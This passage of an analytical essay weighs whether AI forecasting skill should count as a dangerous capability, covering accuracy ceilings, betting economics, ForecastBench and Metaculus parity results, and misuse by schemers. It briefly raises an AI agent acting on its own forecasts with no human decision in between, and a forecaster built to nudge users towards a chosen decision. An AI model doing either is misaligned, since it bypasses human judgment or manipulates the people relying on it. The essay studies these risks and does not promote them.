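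It's also unclear how a company would impose the limit. Forecasting draws on reading, reasoning and searching, so making a model worse at forecasting would probably make it worse at much else. The company could instead distort the final probabilities. If it pushed them all towards 50%, users could push them back with the kind of formula that forecasting teams already use. If it added random errors, users could ask the same question many times, or in many wordings, and average the answers.

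The case against a red line on accuracy is therefore strong, but much of its strength comes from these practical difficulties rather than from the premises about dual use.

### Why biology and cyber have thresholds anyway

Biology and cybersecurity are dual-use too. Vaccine researchers need many of the skills that someone making a biological weapon needs, and the people who repair software look for the same flaws as the people who attack it. If dual use were enough to rule out a threshold, neither field should have one. Three differences might explain why they do:

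| | Biology | Cyber | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dangerous task that honest users rarely need? | Yes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily | Partly: both sides look for flaws, but honest users don't break into systems without permission | Rarely, at least for broad questions |
| Is there a physical bottleneck? | Yes: materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill | Very little | None in making the forecast, but acting on it may take money, troops or followers |
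| How bad can a single use be? | A pandemic | A hospital or power grid shuts down | Usually one decision goes better for the user |

Safeguards can block a harmful task if it is separable from useful ones. For example, a company can refuse to help make a virus more contagious and still answer nearly everything a medical student would ask. It has no similar way to block only the harmful uses of a forecast that answers "Will there be fighting in this district?", because the same answer serves both helpful and harmful ends.

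A physical bottleneck gives testers a definite step to measure, as in the laboratory trials with novices, and lets suppliers of materials refuse suspicious orders. But a threshold doesn't require one, since cyber has thresholds without much of a bottleneck. Dangerous cyber work is also hard to separate from defense, because a defender often has to show that an attack works before anyone will pay to fix the flaw.

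Cyber does resemble biology in how severe a single use can be. A working attack program does its damage when somebody runs it, whereas someone who acts on a good forecast may still be unlucky. A trading fund that makes thousands of small bets can do well from forecasts that are only slightly better than everyone else's. Someone who plans a single coup can't spread the risk this way, and even with a 60% chance of success would still have a 40% chance of failing and going to prison.

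There are exceptions, such as a government that relies heavily on one forecast when deciding whether to invade, or an AI agent that acts on its own forecasts with no human decision in between. These cases are a reason to consider thresholds for particular uses of forecasting, but not a cap on accuracy, since even the thresholds for biology and cyber don't cap a model's skill.

### Public good or private advantage

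Supporters of AI forecasting agree that it could improve many decisions, but they differ on how much attention to give misuse. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued for it as public infrastructure and announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. They wrote for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation better known for warning about AI catastrophes. They compared such bots to Wikipedia and to Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X add to misleading posts. A reader of a story about a proposed law would see the chance that it passes. Officials could ask for an impartial estimate of a risk that the public hadn't noticed yet, such as the theft of an AI company's model. A neutral forecaster might also restrain people who push extreme positions in public arguments.

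The evidence for the bot itself was weak. On 177 past questions, it was 87.7% accurate, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. FutureSearch, a competitor, disputed this and similar results in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. Paleka and colleagues later warned that tests on past events are hard to trust because later information can leak into them. AI forecasters have improved a lot since then, so the proposal no longer depends on that test.

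The comparison with Wikipedia is a bigger problem. Everyone who opens a Wikipedia article sees the same page, but a chatbot answers each user privately, and nobody else knows the question was asked. Phan and colleagues list several dangers that can arise even when everyone means well, including too much trust in machines, neglect of unlikely disasters and self-fulfilling prophecies, but they don't list deliberate misuse.

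Alexander is just as positive, calling AI forecasting "a straight win", unlike most forms of AI. He expects AI to take people's jobs and perhaps threaten their lives, and he thinks good advice about which policies to support would improve the odds of getting through it. His main doubt is whether anyone will listen, because people already have clever AI advisers on their phones and still repeat claims they could disprove with a moment's checking. He includes himself among the people who may not listen. When two AI forecasters gave a treaty he supports a 1% and a 2.2% chance, he decided they were probably bad at that sort of question.

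That doubt weakens Alexander's conclusion more than he allows. He also expects finance to change first, followed by businesses and political consultants. If those users listen to the forecasts and the public doesn't, the technology will mostly help organised groups get what they want from everyone else. Some of those groups will want good things, but "a straight win" overstates that outcome.

*Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes misuse more seriously. It describes three tools. One answers everyday questions about the future as well as a superforecaster would. Another investigates public records to work out what powerful people are doing and why. The third explores plans. A user describes a situation and a proposed action, and the system simulates what happens next hundreds of times, with AI models making each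 person's decisions and a "game master" judging the results. It then reports which outcomes are likely and, in a more ambitious version, where a small change could change the result. That last feature would be as valuable to someone trying to start a war with few resources as to a peace negotiator.

Forethought calls these tools "double-edged swords" that could help unsavoury actors as much as society at large, or more. It describes two kinds of misuse:

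- **Easier scheming.** People could work out plans, some of them illegal, that benefit them at the expense of everyone else.
- **Richer actors buying better foresight.** If spending more on computing keeps improving the forecasts, those who can afford the most could outmanoeuvre or manipulate the rest.

Forethought's answer to both is to distribute the tools widely. When many people have similar analyses, it becomes harder to manipulate them or profit from what they don't know. Its best guess is that the tools would do more good than harm, but it describes this as a judgement call worth revisiting.

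Giving everyone a good forecaster would do more to reduce unequal foresight than to prevent scheming. The rich would lose part of their advantage, although they could still pay for longer searches and more simulations. But schemers would get the tools too, and they start with an advantage over their targets because they know what they are planning. Their targets would have to guess the right question before a forecaster could warn them. Forethought's tool for investigating powerful people might help, since it would look for suspicious behaviour without anyone having to suspect a particular plot. However, it would rely mostly on public information, which competent schemers try to limit.

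The tools also won't spread widely by themselves. Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users at first, with the public benefiting indirectly, for example through better news reporting. Inside a large organisation, somebody also has to risk their reputation to get a new tool adopted. Cheap access, published forecasts and support for slow-moving public bodies would make Forethought's optimism more plausible, but a cap on accuracy would not help bring them about.

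## How accurate forecasts can become and how much advantage accuracy gives

A limit on accuracy would have to be set at a particular score, and the Brier scale has no obvious place for one. Scores improve continuously from 0.25, for someone who always says 50%, to 0, for a perfect forecaster. A forecaster who improves from 0.16 to 0.15 gains no new ability, but she puts slightly better probabilities on the same events, and the people who rely on her make the right choice slightly more often.

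Tests of biological and hacking skill also produce continuous numbers, such as the share of novices who finish a laboratory task. But they count attempts that either succeed or fail, such as growing a virus or breaking into a hospital's network, so a tester can define the dangerous event and measure how often the model causes it. A forecasting model produces probabilities at every level of skill, and a change from 58% to 62% gives the tester no new kind of event to measure.

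A threshold can be set without a natural cutoff. The risk of a crash doesn't jump at the legal alcohol limit for drivers, but lawmakers can choose a limit because they know roughly how the risk rises with each drink, and the relation is similar for most drivers on most roads. An arbitrary limit on forecasting accuracy could work the same way if each gain in accuracy gave people a predictable amount of extra power. That depends on how much more accurate forecasts can become than those of today's best forecasters, and on how much an improvement helps the person who has it.

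### Chance and ignorance

Some of a forecaster's Brier score comes from irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty, which no skill can remove. The Hindustan Times notes, for example, that weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. The rest of the error comes from ignorance, which better information or reasoning could remove. Three weeks before an election, the result is uncertain partly because some voters haven't made up their minds, but once the polls close, it is uncertain only because nobody has counted the votes.

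A forecaster's score alone isn't enough to tell how much of the error comes from chance and how much from ignorance. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 bills a 60% chance of passing, and 60 of them pass. She is perfectly calibrated, her Brier score is 0.24, and she might conclude that the remaining error is due to chance. Then a colleague who knows the committee chairs sorts the same bills into 50 with a 90% chance and 50 with a 30% chance, and he is calibrated too. He scores 0.15, so more than a third of her error came from ignorance. Someone else may find a way to divide his two groups further, so even years of failed attempts to beat a record don't prove that it is the limit of accuracy.

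Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, accept that social systems are predictable only up to a limit but say that nobody knows what that limit is. The limit probably differs between kinds of question. Alexander suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 involves almost no irreducible chance, because someone who fully understood both AI and economics could work out the answer. That seems too strong, since the answer also depends on 24 years of wars, elections and laws. But insight can still improve a forecast on this question more than it can improve a forecast of a football match.

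### The dispute over the ceiling

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Machines easily beat people at chess because it rewards fast calculation, which people are bad at, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like this. They expect most of the remaining error in forecasting to be irreducible, which would leave a more intelligent forecaster little to improve.

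The paper compares AI with a strong opponent, since the trained humans may work in teams and use simple automated tools. It acknowledges that its prediction isn't precise, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration. The word "meaningfully" is a bigger problem, because if an AI beat the best human team by 0.01 on the Brier score, one reader could call the prediction false and another could call the difference trivial.

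*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting markets with very simple statistical models. Over about 7,000 American football games, the Las Vegas market's forecast of the points difference had a typical error of 13.3 points. A model that used only which team was at home and how often each had recently won had a typical error of 13.7 points, 3% more. For 97 films, a play-money market predicted opening-weekend takings only 6% better than a model based on the number of screens and the number of web searches. The researchers concluded that extra information quickly stops helping and that there may be severe limits to prediction.

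One of them, Daniel Reeves, now uses these results to argue that AI will level off near the best humans. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026) that sports leagues work hard to keep games unpredictable, by capping salaries and giving weak teams the first choice of new players. Even learning which teams were playing, and how good they were, reduced the football error by only 0.8 points. The market reduced it by a further 0.4 points, which is small in absolute terms but half as large as the first reduction.

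Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They repeated the comparison using only games between teams with winning records and teams with losing ones, and the markets were still only slightly ahead. Alexander isn't convinced, and his best evidence comes from Metaculus, where professional forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points on mostly geopolitical questions, about three times the football markets' 0.04. That is a good reason not to apply football's ceiling to geopolitics, but it doesn't show that AI will outperform the best humans, because 0.13 might be close to the largest improvement possible.

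The 2010 study also compared forecasting methods with one another, not with the best possible forecast. Two methods that use similar public information can agree closely and still miss the same things.

People in the forecasting business also disagree about how much accuracy can improve. Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that human superforecasters tend to consider themselves nearly optimal. He thinks forecasts could be much more accurate than theirs, though he says he has no evidence for this. Both sides have a commercial interest in their answer, since Schwarz sells AI forecasts that compete with the superforecasters' own.

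AI's recent results fit both views, because AI would roughly match the best human forecasters now whether it was going to surpass them or level off. Alexander puts the chance that it will surpass them at about 70%. In July he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that there should be good evidence within a year and decisive evidence within two.

### Three guesses at the limit

Alexander also tries to estimate how good an ideal forecaster would be. He uses a scale based on Metaculus results, on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores about 100. He then makes three comparisons, which he calls anchors.

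In one estimate, he assumes that AI will improve on the best humans by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models in 2010. He converts that improvement of 3–6% to his scale and gets a score of 56. This applies a result from sports and films to geopolitics, although he has just argued that sports are unusually hard to predict. There is also no particular reason for the gap between two old methods to match the gap between people and the limit of accuracy.

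Another calculation uses Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters who outperform ordinary superforecasters. If AI beats Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats the professionals, it will reach a score of 65. Samotsvety's score in this calculation is 50, based on the team's own account of its record. Alexander calls that account something of an advertisement, and a reviewer told him that 40 was more realistic. Using 40 lowers the ideal score to 45, which is below the 50 he first gave Samotsvety.

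The chess anchor starts from the handicap that a top human needs against a machine. This handicap was about one pawn when computers first beat the world champion and is now 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three. He equates three pawns with three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals, which puts the ideal forecaster at around 85. The result depends heavily on Samotsvety's score, because the same method gives 95 if the team is at 50 and 55 if it is at 40. Chess also involves no chance or hidden information, so a better player can in principle find everything that matters on the board. Forecasters can't do the same, because some outcomes depend on decisions that haven't been made yet, such as what a president will do next month.

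To make these scores easier to interpret, Alexander imagines a market that puts a 50% chance on an event that later happens. On average, the three ideal forecasters would have given it 54%, 56% or 62%. He warns that some of the reference points come from rough calculations done with a lot of help from AI, and that the answer would be completely different if AI turned out much better or worse than past technologies. He uses the reference points to guess the size of the next improvement from the size of earlier ones, so they don't measure the upper limit of accuracy.

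### How a small edge becomes a large one

An average of 54% can come from individual forecasts that are further from 50%. Suppose a calibrated forecaster says 64% half the time and 36% the other half. The probability she gives to the actual outcome averages 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%. Her Brier score is 0.23, only 0.02 better than that of someone who always says 50%.

Now let her bet. Each contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if she is right, so she doubles her stake or loses it. She always backs the side that she considers 64% likely. If she stakes a share f of her money and has a probability p of winning, her money grows at an average rate of

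p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

per bet, where ln is the natural logarithm. The rate is highest when f = 2p − 1. This is the Kelly rule for even odds, a standard formula for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run. For her, it gives a stake of 28%.

She starts with $100, so her first bet leaves her with either $128 or $72. After 17 bets, the most likely result is 11 wins and 6 losses, which leaves her with about $210. After 100 bets with 64 wins, she has more than $5,000. Luck still matters a lot in the short run, and about a quarter of equally skilled forecasters would have less than $100 after 17 bets.

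Alexander's other two anchors would make the money grow faster:

| Average confidence in what happens | Probability given to the likelier side | Share of money staked | Bets needed to double it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 64% | 28% | About 17 |
| 56% | 67% | 34% | About 12 |
| 62% | 74% | 48% | About 6 |

Goel and colleagues accepted that small differences can add up to large advantages in betting and high-speed trading. They doubted that a few percentage points would matter much in politics, policy or business, where important events are rarer and a bad forecast is only one of many reasons a decision can go wrong. A government making a single choice between two equally attractive plans would have a 64% chance of picking the better one with this forecaster's help, instead of 50%. That improvement is worth having, but it cannot compound over a single choice. The same improvement can therefore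 be meaningful to a fund but trivial to a ministry, which makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction harder to judge.

### What stops the money from doubling

The example assumes that she can always find another contract at 50 cents. On a real exchange, her purchases use up the cheapest offers and raise the price. Alexander says that someone who finds a mistake in a prediction market can often put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects itself. In *From Forecasts to a Portfolio*, a case study of betting on the prediction market Kalshi, FutureSearch therefore checks how many contracts are on sale at each price before deciding how much to buy.

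Rivals with similar forecasts have the same effect. Suppose they buy first and push the price to 60 cents. Her forecast is still 64%, but the Kelly stake falls to 10%, and she needs about 205 bets to double her money instead of 17. At 64 cents, she has no reason to bet. Her Brier score is the same in all these cases.

Trading costs create a real cutoff. FutureSearch ignores any market where its forecast and the price differ by less than two percentage points. A forecaster who is always one point better than the price may earn nothing, while one who is three points better can make money. The cutoff depends on the exchange's fees and the skill of the other traders, so it would differ next year or on another exchange.

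Time also limits the gains. A bet locks up money until the event is settled, so FutureSearch prefers a small edge on a market that closes next week to a large one on a market that closes in a year. Seventeen bets in a row take four months if each lasts a week, and 17 years if each lasts a year. Someone could place them all at once, but she would have to divide her money among them, and if they all depended on the same war, she would effectively be making one large bet.

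Many good forecasts are about things the user can't act on. A shopkeeper who learns that a coup abroad is 64% likely, not 50%, will probably run the shop the same way. Other people could act on a forecast but don't know what to ask. Schwarz showed an early version of his system to dozens of people, including middle and senior managers, and was shocked that they couldn't think of questions, even though they spent all day making decisions that depended on what would happen next.

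### Profits so far

*Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Theo Summer, who later co-founded Preseen, turned $35 into roughly $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. Agarwal invested in Preseen, so he has a reason to praise it. The Hindustan Times puts the total at $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

That is nearly 16 doublings, or one every two weeks. With the forecaster's edge of 64% against 50%, it would take about 275 bets made one after another, or nine a week. An AI can examine hundreds of markets in that time. The profit therefore requires a steady supply of badly priced markets that close quickly, but not exceptional accuracy.

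Luck and selection could also explain part of Summer's profit. With fair bets and no fees, a trader with no skill has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million. If a million such people tried, up to 18 would succeed on average, and newspapers would write only about them. Preseen's strong results in public forecasting contests make pure luck unlikely, but they don't show how much of the profit came from better forecasts and how much from finding neglected markets before anyone else did. Summer told Alexander that he couldn't do it again because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were competing for the rest.

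FutureSearch's results are more modest and harder to interpret. The Hindustan Times reports that the company's Kalshi portfolio, which started at $100,000, gained 6% between June and early September. FutureSearch's case study describes a Kalshi portfolio of simulated bets, so the 6% gain may also be simulated. FutureSearch wrote in the study that it didn't yet know whether its forecasts beat the crowd's by enough to make money. However, Schwarz says that the company has made hundreds of trades, and that its profits fluctuate wildly because the sample is small.

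FutureSearch has also told Alexander that it is beating the stock market by 25%. The stock rankings it published in August 2025 looked extremely good ten months later, but Schwarz sees this mostly as evidence that the company's method was good when it published them.

A trader can also make a fortune without being good at forecasting. Schwarz says that most AIs that profit on Polymarket, another prediction market, exploit differences between prices, react first to news or earn a margin by offering to both buy and sell. Some human traders have bought television antennas to see live events a fraction of a second before their rivals, according to the radio station WYSU (2026). Others may have inside information. In January an anonymous trader made $400,000 on Polymarket by betting on the fall of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, which raised concerns about insider trading, according to Fortune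 (2026). Someone who already knows the outcome gets an excellent Brier score on that question, but the score is no evidence of how well she would forecast the next one.

### What an accuracy threshold would measure

A threshold on accuracy would mostly measure how well a system does research. Schwarz estimates that more than 80% of the work of forecasting is finding and reasoning about facts that people can already check. Developers want AI systems to get better at research for many other reasons, so forecasting scores would probably keep rising even if nobody tried to build a better forecaster.

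An accuracy threshold wouldn't measure how far one user is ahead of everyone else. Suppose a regulator sets it at a Brier score of 0.16 on a fixed set of questions, where lower is better. In one year, every trader has a system that scores 0.15, so all of them cross the threshold but none has an advantage. In another year, a single fund has a system that scores 0.17 while everyone else's scores 0.20. The fund has a large advantage but doesn't cross the threshold.

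If a regulator set a limit on the lead instead, a developer's safeguards would switch on and off as its competitors released new models, and the developer would have to know how good the secret systems were. Schwarz doubts anyone could find out. He describes a hedge fund that tried to judge within five minutes whether breaking news would move the price of bitcoin, and he doesn't think outsiders watching the price would have noticed if the fund had succeeded.

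An advantage can also be limited to a few subjects, which an average score doesn't show. FutureSearch concentrates on elections, geopolitics and economics, and avoids sports and cryptocurrency markets because specialised traders have better models and data there.

A benchmark score wouldn't measure some of the most valuable foresight. Alexander expects a much better forecaster to be better at spotting dangers that nobody has thought to ask about, such as a new pandemic. Chandak and colleagues wrote their training questions without a list of possible answers partly for this reason. Someone who notices such a danger a month early can buy supplies, sell shares or warn people before anyone has written a benchmark question about it.

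## Matching human superforecasters as a proposed danger line

Accuracy has no natural cutoff, but the score of the best human forecasters is an easily recognised point on the scale. A rule could require safeguards for any AI system that reaches parity with superforecasters, meaning that its accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from theirs.

No company, regulator or researcher is known to have proposed this rule. Shevlane and colleagues came closest when they treated a high score in forecasting competitions as a possible sign of political skill, but they set no threshold and didn't mention superforecasters. Others who considered the subject were mostly hopeful. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) acknowledges that better forecasting might make AI systems more powerful in general, but says it is likely to reduce the risk of catastrophe by helping institutions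 make good decisions. Phan and colleagues called their bot superhuman because it roughly matched the accuracy of a crowd of forecasters, and they offered it as a public service.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using AI forecasts as a safeguard. A government or outside agency would run forecasting models that can read every leading lab's code and research notes. The models would estimate the chance of, for example, a biological disaster if a lab carries on as planned, and regulators would act on those estimates. More accurate models would make this scheme work better.

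### Why someone might draw the line there

The case for parity therefore has to rest on general arguments about thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. "Dangerous foresight" is too vague to meet that standard, but "as accurate as superforecasters on a public benchmark" seems to meet it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, though they are an imperfect proxy for it. For example, a regulator can compare a forecasting system's benchmark score with that of superforecasters even if they can't estimate the chance that the system will help somebody overthrow a government.

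The comparison with people also makes the score easier for non-specialists to understand. A minister who has never heard of Brier scores can immediately understand that a model forecasts as well as the best people her government could hire.

The most interesting argument for this threshold is that, once an AI passes it, human disagreement would no longer be a reliable warning that the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI gives a ceasefire a 20% chance of lasting and a panel of superforecasters gives it 60%. As long as the panel has the better record, the disagreement is a reason to look for the AI's mistake. Once the AI has the better record, the panel is more likely to be wrong, and a user who overrules the AI will usually make worse decisions. Losing that warning would matter a great deal if the AI had a systematic bias, or if somebody had built it to nudge users towards a particular decision.

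### What ForecastBench found

Most of the evidence about parity comes from ForecastBench, which publishes 500 questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates by filling in templates from data series. One from September 2025 asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre medley record a month later. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One asked whether American health officials would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. A forecaster's overall score weights the two halves equally.

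Dataset questions suit machines because answering them mostly involves looking up numbers and calculating how often something has happened before. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill, since they often require judgment about events with no close precedent.

The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and the newest AI systems have answered entirely different ones, so comparing them relies on the benchmark's adjustment for question difficulty. For a market question, the benchmark takes the forecaster's score and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017, because they averaged 0.083 on their 57 market questions with known outcomes and the market averaged 0.100. The negative score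 means that they did better than the market price. An AI that scored 0.060 on easier questions, where the market scored 0.070, would have a better raw score than the superforecasters but a worse adjusted score of −0.010.

Dataset questions have no market price to subtract, so the benchmark's statistical model uses older AI models to compare the superforecasters with the new systems, much as fans can compare two tennis players who have never met by their results against shared opponents.

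In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters' median forecast. GPT-4.5 achieved 60% of the possible improvement over always forecasting 50%, and the superforecasters achieved 68%. If the trend continued, the best model would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

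Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap had narrowed to 0.017 by January. Two outside entries had tied for the best AI score. xAI gave its model search tools and averaged eight forecasts, while the startup Cassi used a longer process with several models. Many forecasters expected slower progress than the trend implied. In a survey published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, and the median expert said 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

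In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. Its evidence was a set of p-values, each the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually reject equal accuracy only when the p-value is below 0.05.

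Failing to find a difference between a model and superforecasters doesn't show that they forecast equally well. On a handful of questions, even a mediocre forecaster would be statistically indistinguishable from a superforecaster. If a model counts as dangerous whenever no difference is found, one slightly worse than the superforecasters could be classed as dangerous after a short test and safe after a long one. A regulator could fix this by choosing a margin, such as 0.01 Brier points, and asking whether the model is probably within it. But the regulator would then have to justify the margin, and parity was appealing because it seemed to make such choices unnecessary.

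The institute said that the evidence fitted parity with superforecasters better than AI superiority, and that comparisons with forecasts from 2024 become less reliable over time. It planned to bring the superforecasters back in autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results from that round by early December.

### Matches against current forecasters

Metaculus runs a comparison that doesn't depend on old human forecasts. Each season, a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answers some of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It then combines the Pros' forecasts, combines those of the ten best bots, and scores one team against the other. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

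| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring match used 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Metaculus found that the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so there is practically no evidence of a difference between the teams.

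The Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, received more attention. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won it for the first time. The Hindustan Times reported that AI systems also came second and fifth, with humans third and fourth, but warned that the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The scoring also rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which helps a bot that can read the news continuously. In Telling the Future (2026), Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes the company's agent reading election results in Amharic for one Cup question and following Vatican newsletters for another. He compared results like these to exhibition matches.

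The matches against the Pros are therefore better evidence than the Cup. They are also the best reason to believe ForecastBench's result, because they support the same conclusion with different questions and current human forecasts.

### Doubts about the comparison

The most persistent critic of the parity claim is Good Judgment. Although it sells human forecasts, several of its objections are good ones.

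Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published a week after the July announcement, mainly objects that the superforecasters stopped competing two years ago. They had also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research on the original tournaments found that teams consistently do better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that they faced many questions under severe time pressure, with about eight people forecasting each one. A client's basic order from the company gets at least sixteen forecasters, who can also revise their answers as news arrives.

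Metaculus's results address the complaint about age. In July, Good Judgment itself cited Metaculus as a place where the Pros still won every season by a large margin, but that was no longer true of the spring and summer matches. The complaint about teamwork is harder to dismiss, because combining ten people's forecasts isn't the same as letting them argue and change their minds. A well-run team of superforecasters may therefore still be ahead of every AI system.

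Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. One counted as a market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, though answering it takes a climate database more than political judgment. The benchmark also has only yes-or-no questions, while clients often want a range of possible values. But in Metaculus's spring match, the bots did better than the Pros on questions with numerical answers and worse on yes-or-no ones. This is weak evidence, because there were only 21 numerical questions, but it goes against the idea that a wider range of questions would favour people.

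Another concern is that many AI systems enter ForecastBench, and if enough of them try, one will eventually pass the superforecasters by chance. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard that counts only dataset questions. By mid-April, after more outcomes had come in, only one still ranked above them.

The most serious doubt is that entrants to ForecastBench's main leaderboard may be copying market prices, since on market questions they see a recent price before they forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts were almost identical to those prices, with a correlation of 0.994. In August 2026, Dominus compared entrants' accuracy with that of the prices they saw. Of the 527 entrants with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correcting for multiple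 tests.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Tested separately, both beat the price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers the separate tests fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That is too generous to Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out for topping the leaderboard. Much of the data behind that ranking was then counted again as evidence of its skill.

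The market price helps weaker systems a great deal. Dominus compared runs of the benchmark's own basic models with and without it, using the Brier Index, on which constant 50% forecasts score 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. Those models couldn't search the web, so the best systems presumably depend on the price much less. But Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market's and reconsiders when they disagree. In an earlier version, this improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, almost half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

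Looking at market prices is reasonable in everyday forecasting, and many of the superforecasters did it too. It matters for a danger threshold because the most worrying questions, such as whether a particular colonel will join a coup or a particular official will report a bribe, have no market. A system that matches superforecasters when both can see a good market price may do worse than them when there isn't one, and ForecastBench's overall score can't show which systems would.

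### Which humans?

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that when recent studies compare AI with superforecasters, they usually mean the combined forecast of a group of experts, not one person's forecast. A reader of Bastani and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this is unfair to AI, because a crowd's median is typically more accurate than any of its members. But the strongest AI entries also combine many forecasts, so the comparison is less uneven than it looks.

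Comparing individuals doesn't always favour AI, either. In the spring match, the two teams were nearly level, but nine of the ten Pros individually ranked above every bot. In the summer, four did. A regulator judging the spring match could have found AI roughly equal by comparing teams or clearly behind by comparing individuals.

The regulator would also have to decide which tools the human forecasters may use. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If those in the comparison can use the latest AI, each improvement in AI will also improve their forecasts and raise the threshold, so a powerful model could stay below it indefinitely. Barring them from using AI would tie the threshold to a way of forecasting that is becoming rare.

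Even the published human score can change when the forecasts stay the same. On ForecastBench's index for market questions, where higher is better, the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. According to Dominus, the questions in the pool had become harder, and the index converts scores using the difficulty of the whole pool. Two evaluators who used the benchmark four months apart could therefore disagree about the score a model had to reach. Careful rules could settle all of this, but parity would then lose much of its appeal, because it would depend on technical choices that few ministers would understand.

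### What changes when the skill is cheap

Even if the measurement problems were solved, it would remain unclear whether matching superforecasters makes a machine dangerous. Governments, charities and companies already buy superforecasters' predictions, and no government appears to treat those sales as dangerous. If it is safe to let people hire superforecasters, any danger from a machine with exactly the same skill must come from differences between using a machine and hiring people.

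An AI's most obvious advantages over human superforecasters are cost and speed. An AI forecast takes a few dollars and a few minutes, far less than even the Hindustan Times's figures for a human superforecast, which are more than $10,000 and about a week. Speed matters most when events are moving quickly, as in a coup, when a faction can't wait a week for a forecast of how the navy will react.

Lower costs also allow far more forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* considers a question that depends on ten other yes-or-no events, which can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. At $10,000 each, forecasts for every combination would cost over $10 million, and one human team doing one a week would need almost 20 years. At the $8 that Scott Alexander paid for his forecast about colds, they would cost about $8,200. (The comparison flatters AI, because a human team would skip most of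 the combinations, and AI still seems to be worse than superforecasters at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?")

Privacy may be the most important difference. Someone who wants sixteen superforecasters to assess a plan for bribing judges has to tell sixteen people about it. If each has even a 5% chance of going to the police, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 56%. A company that hosts an AI system might also notice the request, but a plotter who runs a model on their own computer doesn't have to tell anyone. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) advertises a small forecasting model that runs on a single graphics chip and can be installed privately. The accuracy claim is the company's own, but people could run a good forecaster in private even if it weren't quite as good as a superforecaster.

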